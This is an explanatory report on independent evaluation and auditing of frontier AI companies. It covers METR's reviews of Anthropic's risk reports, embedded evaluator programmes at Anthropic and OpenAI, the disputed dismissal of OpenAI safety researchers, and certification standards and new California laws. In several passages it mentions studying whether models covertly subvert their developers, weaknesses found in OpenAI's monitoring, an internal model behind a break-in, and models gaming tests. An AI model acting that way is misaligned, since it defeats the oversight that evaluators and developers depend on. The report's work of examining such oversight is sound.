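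## What can outside evaluators verify, and how independent are they?

An outsider can test a model, review a company's risk report or audit the company itself. Testers give the model tasks and record what it does. They can confirm or refute a reported score, but the test doesn't show them how the company used it. Reviewers judge whether the evidence in a risk report supports its conclusion, but the company selected that evidence. Auditors also examine company records, question staff and ask for what the company left out. An audit might expose a chief executive's false statement to the directors about which products had passed a safety review, but the other two methods almost certainly would not.

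Some outside evaluators get partial access. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they could interview OpenAI's researchers but could not search its systems.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to mean verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. The standards are needed because a company that claims very little leaves an auditor little to refute.

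These audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and harms that emerge from widespread use, such as addiction to AI. They would also cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest level is an audit over a limited period, and the highest is a continuous audit.

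| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of particular systems | Much of the information the company provides | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the whole company, with more non-public information | Less of what the company states | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
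| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with continuous verification | Little enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An audit at AAL-2, the level recommended for the leading companies, would probably catch an executive who repeated an outdated figure or misunderstood a test. It might not catch one who had staff hide the relevant records, because only AAL-4 is meant to rule out that kind of deception.

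AAL-1 was also the best of current practice, and most outside assessments fell short of it, relying on public information and products. Developers who gave evaluators more access usually did so under individual contracts, and the public rarely saw the terms. These developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI systems and stand to gain from more demand for such work. The co-authors placed current practice at the bottom of their own scale, although this interest might have tempted them to exaggerate what evaluators can already do.

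An audit's conclusion can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Under that rule, a chief executive who cites last spring's audit to defend this autumn's model would be making an unsupported claim, even if the audit was excellent.

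### A review of one risk report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covers the risk that a model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of its draft report, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

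A review by METR (2026), published on 8 May, went further in separating a company's conclusion from the support for it. It examined the section on automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating R&D in any field. Its evidence included tests of the model's research ability, internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how staff used the model. Much of this evidence was not public. METR saw some of the unpublished material, partly through earlier projects with Anthropic, but did not assess whether the company was right to leave it out of the report.

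METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The argument also had a gap because Anthropic had considered only whether a model could automate research completely. AI could contribute to the danger before that point by greatly speeding up research. METR recommended a larger survey with better questions, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

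METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That absence is some evidence because many people had been using the model, though it would be poor evidence about a secret model. Anthropic's directors had therefore received a report whose conclusion was probably true but which did not contain enough evidence to establish it.

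Anthropic planned to change the public report in response to METR's review, so METR wrote an updated version of the review. METR published both versions and recommended that people read the original, which covered the report as Anthropic first wrote it. This is good practice because a critic could otherwise look mistaken once the company corrects its report.

### What the public version left out

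METR returned to the same subject in November with much more evidence. Its staff worked on an assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time people and around fifteen interviews. METR also saw internal test scores, forecasts and data on computing power, and the private version of Anthropic's August risk report.

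In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates" how much research was accelerating.

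*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

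The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But readers would probably have assumed a comfortable margin, which Anthropic's own authors did not think they had. Only someone who could read both versions could have noticed the discrepancy. The employees who receive the full report could have objected to the sentence, but it still appeared in the version METR reviewed.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. An analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps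 80%.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This evidence is weaker because the figure came from informal polls and interviews. METR had faulted Anthropic in May for relying on a survey with similar problems, so this figure deserves the same caution.

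Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The agreement allowed METR to disclose the redactions, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He also said this project was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had announced in October. The November findings therefore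 show what outsiders can do with unusual access, but not how the October terms work in practice.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with continuing access to its staff, systems and documents. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Reuters reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague.

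METR's team has the widest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Enough for narrowly defined investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require limited redactions |
| Third (METR) | Close to that of an employee | Similar to the second tier |

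Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's own practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. An unreasonable redaction would therefore embarrass Anthropic somewhat, but nobody can overrule it.

Outside evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Privacy readily justifies withholding customer data. Anthropic withholds architecture details because evaluators may also work for other companies, although Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

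The exclusion of privileged material may matter more for claims by leaders. At OpenAI, Mira Murati heard that lawyers had exempted a model from safety review. An embedded evaluator at Anthropic who heard a similar claim could ask whether the exemption existed, but might not be allowed to read the legal advice behind it. The same problem could arise after an incident if outside lawyers ran the investigation.

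SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has much less freedom than METR. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's permission to publish. It has already published a trial review of the previous report, and Anthropic has said it would consider giving it wider access and publication rights after the current review. Until SecureBio has those rights, readers can't assume that a critical review would have been published.

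Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business that the consulting firm Accenture bought this year. Faculty's planned work includes simulated attacks on models, tests of whether models behave as intended, and tests of safeguards. Anthropic says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. New partners must show that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills before they receive more access and rights.

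### OpenAI's assessors

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme that followed on 16 November, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations and gave each a particular subject:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
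- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model is rewarded for successful results. It has also agreed in outline to test OpenAI's monitoring again, after its October exercise found new weaknesses.
- Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training, and look for gaps in them.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

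ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors can receive, depending on what each evaluation needs: source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. This is serious technical access, and assessors could use it to expose a false claim about how a model behaved.

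But all four assignments concern models and safeguards. As OpenAI describes them, none covers what executives told directors or whether a particular release followed the company's Preparedness Framework.

Apollo's assignment is the most precise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post in an AI newsletter, quotes the four claims Apollo will assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

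A single well-documented attempt would refute the claim about internal use. Apollo cannot prove that claim, because it has six people for four months and the logs may be incomplete. At most, it could honestly report that it searched in certain ways and found nothing. Apollo has promised to publish its methods and limitations, including the questions it could not assess, so readers should be able to tell how thorough the search was.

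Most of the criticism has been about access to people. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's staff messages on Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

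OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees, which helps when they already know whom to ask. This option does little for an employee who has seen something wrong and wants to tell an assessor without alerting management.

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or repeating gossip. It also benefits readers, because an attestation commits OpenAI to a statement it may later have to defend.

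But the rule gives OpenAI considerable control over testimony, which is often the best evidence of what a leader knew. If an assessor heard something like the general counsel's answer to Murati, it could not publish the answer unless OpenAI confirmed it or there was other proof. The assessor could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that it concerned the chief executive.

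Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI chose credible partners and useful subjects, but that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He is right about the pledge, because an employee can normally talk to any colleague and read ordinary internal messages, and the assessors can do neither. OpenAI has presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which commits the company to much less than Altman promised.

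### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute that had begun a few weeks earlier made the access rules especially sensitive. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

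Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his account that the company told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that OpenAI gave him no details and that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

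Balesni gave a similar account, saying OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that other employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

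The accounts agree that contact with outsiders played some part in the dismissals. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's sources as saying that OpenAI had accused the three researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further. It is still disputed whether the researchers broke a rule, and whether that was the real reason OpenAI dismissed them.

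Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were retaliation or ordinary discipline without knowing which information the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share. The researchers have a motive to present an ordinary disciplinary case as retaliation, and OpenAI has a motive to do the reverse. Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but METR was among the assessors the company announced in November, which counts slightly in OpenAI's favour.

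Whoever is right, a researcher who has just seen three colleagues leave may decide to answer only the questions an evaluator asks. Evaluators also need staff to mention problems that nobody thought to ask about. A written list of what employees may tell each evaluator would make them less afraid of making an honest mistake. OpenAI's list of approved contacts partly addresses this, but it protects the people on it more than it protects anyone else.

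### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. They can decide not to invite a critic back, though an evaluator they choose can still reach an unfavorable verdict, as METR's November findings show. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to keep companies from seeking out lenient auditors. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. OpenAI's protocols include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

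METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens (units of model use). As in the Hugging Face investigation, METR's need for companies to invite it back probably threatens its independence more than the free tokens do.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that METR is not really independent of Anthropic because both have roots in the AI safety movement. METR's published work is some evidence against this, since it has twice found Anthropic's public case on automated research weaker or more reassuring than it should have been. But evaluators who share a company's outlook can still share its blind spots. For example, those who already expect AI to speed up AI research might examine a claim that it is doing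 so less critically than a sceptic would.

Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays it directly for the first phase of the work and is also its business partner. Clubic reports that each company plans to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint group to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A harsh report about Claude's safety could hurt sales that Accenture profits from.

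Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to become dependent on Anthropic's fees. But American rules generally bar financial auditors of any size from having a direct business relationship with the companies they audit. By that standard, Faculty can usefully test Anthropic's models but is a poor choice to judge the company. Anthropic thinks that the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work.

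A possible sale can also create a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Still, Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and the main readers of its work will be OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire seems more like a specialist helping OpenAI than a check on what the company's leaders say.

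### The dispute over publication

Shortly before Anthropic announced its terms, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open, and the final terms for METR are consistent with that. SecureBio's terms are closer to what the companies had reportedly wanted.

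The companies have good reasons for some secrecy. It keeps details of safeguards from attackers and training methods from competitors, and it may let employees speak more freely because they know their words will not appear in a newspaper.

METR published its own proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR promised to describe these limits in its report on Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

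*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a stronger case for publication. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and took part in the Hugging Face investigation, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. She argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for an auditor to give a simple verdict. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the tests. Companies also rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. If experts don't publish their reasoning, other researchers cannot find mistakes in it or develop better standards.

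Cotra's argument is convincing for estimates of risk but much weaker for claims about procedure. Readers lose little by not seeing the minutes if an evaluator reports that a committee met two days after a release. But a conclusion that a risk is low depends on a long chain of judgements that other experts might make differently. The secrecy rules are therefore most harmful for risk estimates, which are already the least reliable of the evaluators' opinions.

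Companies could publish more without giving away their methods. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its finding that research is going about twice as fast, which reveals little about how to achieve that speedup. If evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator could read the unredacted version and say whether it reached the same conclusion. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, but they would no longer depend on one team's judgement.

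### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can, so the examiners work on site to spot dangerous decisions early. According to Clubic, Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

The biggest difference between federal bank examiners and METR is legal power. American law lets examiners look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination can be a crime. METR has only the access Anthropic agreed to give it. If an executive refuses to answer a question, METR can mention the refusal in its report but cannot compel an answer.

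The number of evaluators also matters. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people with near-employee access face nearly as many documents as an employee does, and they also have to design their own tests. But a larger team can miss the main problem. In 2012 more than a hundred federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, yet none sat in the investment office whose trades lost the bank about $6 billion. Where evaluators look may matter as much as how many there are, and METR's staff can at least set many of their own priorities.

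Bank examiners work for the government. Banks pay much of the cost through compulsory fees, but they can't choose their examiners or stop paying after a bad report. A company's freedom to withhold money therefore threatens evaluators' independence more than the company funding itself does. A compulsory levy on AI developers could fund evaluators without making them dependent on any one developer's goodwill.

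METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners usually keep their reports confidential. But a bank regulator can order a bank to change even when the report stays secret. METR has no such power over Anthropic, so its influence depends mainly on what it can tell the public, which each redaction reduces.

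## How does assurance differ from certification?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide assurance by giving readers a conclusion, the reasons for it, and the doubts that remain. A certificate confirms only that its holder meets a published standard, so a chief executive can truthfully announce that the company is certified even if the standard has little to do with the safety claim at issue.

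A leader who wants to back up a safety claim could cite any of four kinds of document.

| | Company's own declaration | Internal audit opinion | Outside assurance report | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the criteria? | The company | The auditors and the board, often from company policy | Usually the company, sometimes from a professional body's list | The publisher of the standard, though the company proposes the scope |
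| Who reaches the conclusion? | Managers | The head of internal audit | An outside practitioner | A certification body |
| Who may rely on it? | Its audience, at their own risk | The board and management | The intended readers, who may or may not include the public | Anyone, within the stated scope |
| How long does it last? | Until the company changes it | It covers a past date or period | It covers a past date or period | Often three years, with yearly checks |
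| What happens if it is wrong? | The company may correct it, and the law sometimes penalises it | The board can demand a correction | The practitioner can withdraw it, and may face discipline or a lawsuit | The certifier can suspend or withdraw it |

The criteria deserve the closest look, because a company that sets itself easy rules can pass an honest audit. For example, outsiders check each year whether Anthropic followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic wrote that policy and can change it.

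### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they inspect records, test controls and often confirm facts with outsiders, until they have enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. For limited assurance, they do much less, mostly asking questions and looking for inconsistencies. American accountants call the first an examination and the second a review.

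The level of assurance also determines how the accountant words the conclusion. Suppose an AI company states that every model it released last year had the required approval. After an examination, the accountant could write that "in our opinion" the statement is fairly stated in all material respects. After a lighter engagement under international standards, the accountant would write that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the statement is materially wrong. In an American review, the accountant usually writes that they are not aware of any material changes the statement needs.

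Readers can easily read too much into the negative wording, "nothing has come to our attention." In the invented audit of twelve releases, one release had no approval, and the safety team's list omitted it. An accountant who questioned the safety team and compared its list with the minutes might not have noticed the omission. The accountant could then have truthfully reported that nothing had come to their attention, even though the company's statement was false. Reasonable assurance is not a guarantee either, and accounting standards do not attach a fixed probability to limited or reasonable assurance.

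Gomez and colleagues suggested that auditors offer only "limited assurance" when a company withholds evidence. Accountants use the term more strictly, to mean a level of work that they and the client agree on at the start. If the company then withholds evidence the accountant needs, the accountant must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. Switching down to limited assurance would make the company's refusal look like an ordinary choice of service.

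AI evaluators don't have to use these formulas, but their conclusions often take one form or the other. For example, if Apollo Research finds no attempts at subversion at OpenAI, its conclusion will have the negative form. The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues instead grade how much auditors can see and what they have to take on trust.

### SOC 2 reports

Business customers of AI companies often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company decides which of the others to include. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period,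 often six to twelve months. Usually, only customers who have agreed to keep the report confidential read it.

A SOC 2 report is therefore assurance, not certification. Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II on a help page about its certifications, alongside ISO 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management. Many companies mix up the terms this way, but the difference can matter because an accountant can issue a SOC 2 report with a qualified opinion or a list of failed controls. A customer who hears only that a company "has SOC 2" doesn't know what the accountant concluded.

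A good SOC 2 report could support a security claim, for example that former employees promptly lose access to the systems that hold a model's weights, if those systems are in scope. It could not support a claim that the model gives no meaningful help to someone building a weapon, because SOC 2's criteria don't cover what a model can do.

Even this established kind of assurance has problems with quality. The Journal of Accountancy reports that accountants have warned that a push for "fast and easy" SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity. The AICPA has since issued guidance on the risks in SOC 2 work for the accountants who inspect one another's firms. It has also proposed stronger rules on evidence and risk assessment, but according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), it had issued no final standard by 22 August. If companies can shop for an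 easy report in a licensed profession with published criteria, they could do so at least as easily among AI evaluators, who have no licensing or published criteria.

### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, choose controls, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong. The organisation sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. It explains in a statement of applicability which of the standard's listed controls it uses and why it leaves out others.

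A certification body first checks whether the documents are complete and the organisation is ready, then whether staff follow the system in practice. If they do, it issues a certificate, normally for three years. It returns at least once a year and audits the system again before renewal.

An accreditation body, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, assesses whether a certifier is competent and impartial. General rules for certifiers already barred them from selling consultancy on management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for those who certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI. But a company can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited certifier, so a careful reader also checks the certifier's accreditation.

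Anthropic announced its certification under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025 and called itself "one of the first frontier AI labs" to obtain it. Schellman Compliance, an accredited body, issued the certification. Its first assessment predated ISO/IEC 42006, which contains the rules on AI expertise, although later visits may have followed them. The certification appears in *Listings for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), part of a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

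Anthropic's help page lists the certification for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and refers users of consumer products to another page. Customers can request the documents through the company's trust portal. They should read the scope statement first, because a scope limited to commercial products could exclude research models that only employees use. That would be a large gap for catastrophic risks, because OpenAI had never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

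Other developers' credentials also tend to cover the products they sell to businesses. Google has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its cloud services, and OpenAI has SOC 2 Type II reports on business products such as ChatGPT Enterprise. This is unsurprising, because corporate customers ask for these documents and mainly want to know whether a supplier will protect their data.

### What one certificate shows

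A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) shows how little a certificate needs to contain. A-LIGN, a certification body, issued it to Automation Anywhere, which sells office automation software and is not a frontier developer. The certificate runs from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028, and A-LIGN monitors the company during that time. It relates to the company's "Artificial Intelligence Management System" and the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, within a defined scope, and identifies the version of the statement of applicability that the company adopted in June 2025.

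A reader can conclude that A-LIGN found a management system that met the standard, but not that a particular model is safe. A frontier developer with the same certificate could have a written procedure for testing whether models help with biological weapons, trained staff who follow it and a signed record of every test, yet use questions so easy that any model would pass. A demanding auditor might object, because risk assessments under the standard are supposed to give valid results. But the auditor would need to know a great deal about biology and language models to see that the questions were too easy.

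At the release rate Gomez and colleagues reported, the developer would also bring out about ten major models before the certificate expired. The certifier would check on yearly visits whether the company still followed its procedure for new models, but wouldn't test each model.

The same gap has appeared in medicine. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the inspectors. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that a certifier in this position had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the products or examine the company's business records, but did have to act on evidence that the products might not meet the requirements. European rules later made unannounced visits compulsory for medical devices. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require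 them, so a certifier who relies on announced visits and selected records could also miss a determined deception at an AI company.

### What certification adds

Certification still has advantages over a report a company commissions privately. OpenAI did not publish the criteria CrowdStrike used to validate its incident findings, but anyone can buy ISO/IEC 42001 and read the requirements. Accreditation also gives outsiders some evidence that the certifier is competent, whereas a company can hire almost anyone to write a private report.

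A certified company also has to let the auditors back in for continued checks, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if it finds serious failures that the company doesn't correct. Withdrawal matters only if customers or regulators notice, so public registries are important.

Unlike METR's reviews, a certificate does not explain where a company's reasoning about risk is weak. Certification is better suited to claims about procedure, such as the claim that a company assesses every new model before release.

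### AIUC-1

A newer standard, AIUC-1, involves testing AI agents directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes the standard and, according to Fieldguide (2026), offers certification, auditing and insurance for agents. In February, Schellman became the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1 (Schellman, 2026). Bramwell (2026) reports in *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* that in May, after an audit by Schellman, AIUC certified the agents of Fieldguide, which makes AI software for auditors.

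Later in the year the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes it as a SOC 2 examination combined with AIUC-1 certification, including new technical tests every quarter. The customer would get an accountant's opinion on a company's controls and a certificate for its agents. Quarterly tests suit fast-changing products much better than a yearly visit does. But AIUC-1 is for agents that businesses sell and use. A certificate for a customer-service agent would be little evidence of whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack once someone removed the agent's safeguards.

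AIUC also has more roles than a body in the ISO system usually does. It publishes the standard, authorises the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance. Selling insurance could make AIUC stricter, because an insurer that bears the cost of claims loses money when it certifies dangerous agents. It could also make AIUC more lenient, because each company it certifies is a possible insurance customer. A separate accreditation body would reduce this conflict of interest.

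### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The White House Accord commits the companies that signed it to use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but does not define either term. Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, calls this a critical gap. Two developers could claim to have met the commitment after assessments of very different quality. An evaluator might have helped design the controls it later judged, or agreed to a scope that left out the largest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the assessors' work. She also suggests accreditation "where appropriate".

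Desai has a commercial interest, because Schellman sells accredited assurance, as the article discloses. Schellman has also certified Anthropic, which signed the accord. Readers can check her criticism against the accord, which is one page long, and the National Law Review found the same omissions. Her interest is more of a reason to be cautious about the remedy. If the accord required accreditation in its current form, firms such as Schellman would benefit, while METR or Apollo might have to spend scarce time meeting rules written for other kinds of audit. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

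There is also a case for leaving the accord vague for now. If a standard prescribed today's tests, companies might keep running them even after researchers found that models could recognise and game them. An evaluator with a better test might find that customers wanted only the official one. The National Law Review warns that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete, and suggests that a requirement for effective controls and independent testing would stay useful for longer.

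This is a strong argument against prescribing specific tests, but it gives little reason not to define independence. Rules that bar auditors from assessing their own work or tying their fee to the result don't depend on the state of machine learning. The signatories could adopt such rules now and let evaluators choose and publish their own tests. The argument has some force against defining competence, since it is hard to say who is qualified to use a method that researchers are still inventing.

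### Auditors created by law

Legislators have begun to fill the gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on 9 September 2026, and a federal bill would go further.

| Scheme | What it requires | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | The state sets criteria for "independent verification organizations" and designates those that qualify; developers need not hire one | In force from 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 May 2027 | A state credential for the auditor |
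| California's AB 1405 | Anyone who conducts a covered AI audit must register and follow rules on independence and reporting | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | An audit report |
| FRONTIER Act, for large developers | A yearly outside audit of whether the developer followed its safety framework | At the earliest, a year after enactment | An audit report |
| FRONTIER Act, for very large developers | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed organisation of whether the developer's risk controls are adequate | At the earliest, a year after the first suitable licence | An assurance report at least every six months |

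None of these schemes certifies that a model is safe. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom describes SB 813 as a framework for "certifying independent verification organizations", so the state certifies the organizations that do the checking. The full text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly disclaims any state endorsement of an AI system. A chief executive who called a model "state-certified" after an audit by one of these organizations would be making a false claim.

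California must consider an organisation's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses when deciding whether it qualifies as a verifier. A company may pay a verifier at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The state must also develop procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, taking account of failings such as misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity.

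Developers might hire a designated verifier voluntarily because an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer could use a favourable audit to show that it took care, but if it ignored a serious finding, the injured party could cite that finding against it.

AB 1405 has stricter rules on independence. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign an audit to anyone who, within the past twelve months, had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company. Their reports must describe any limits on the audit and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep the reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Licensed accountants in good standing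 are treated as already meeting some of the requirements.

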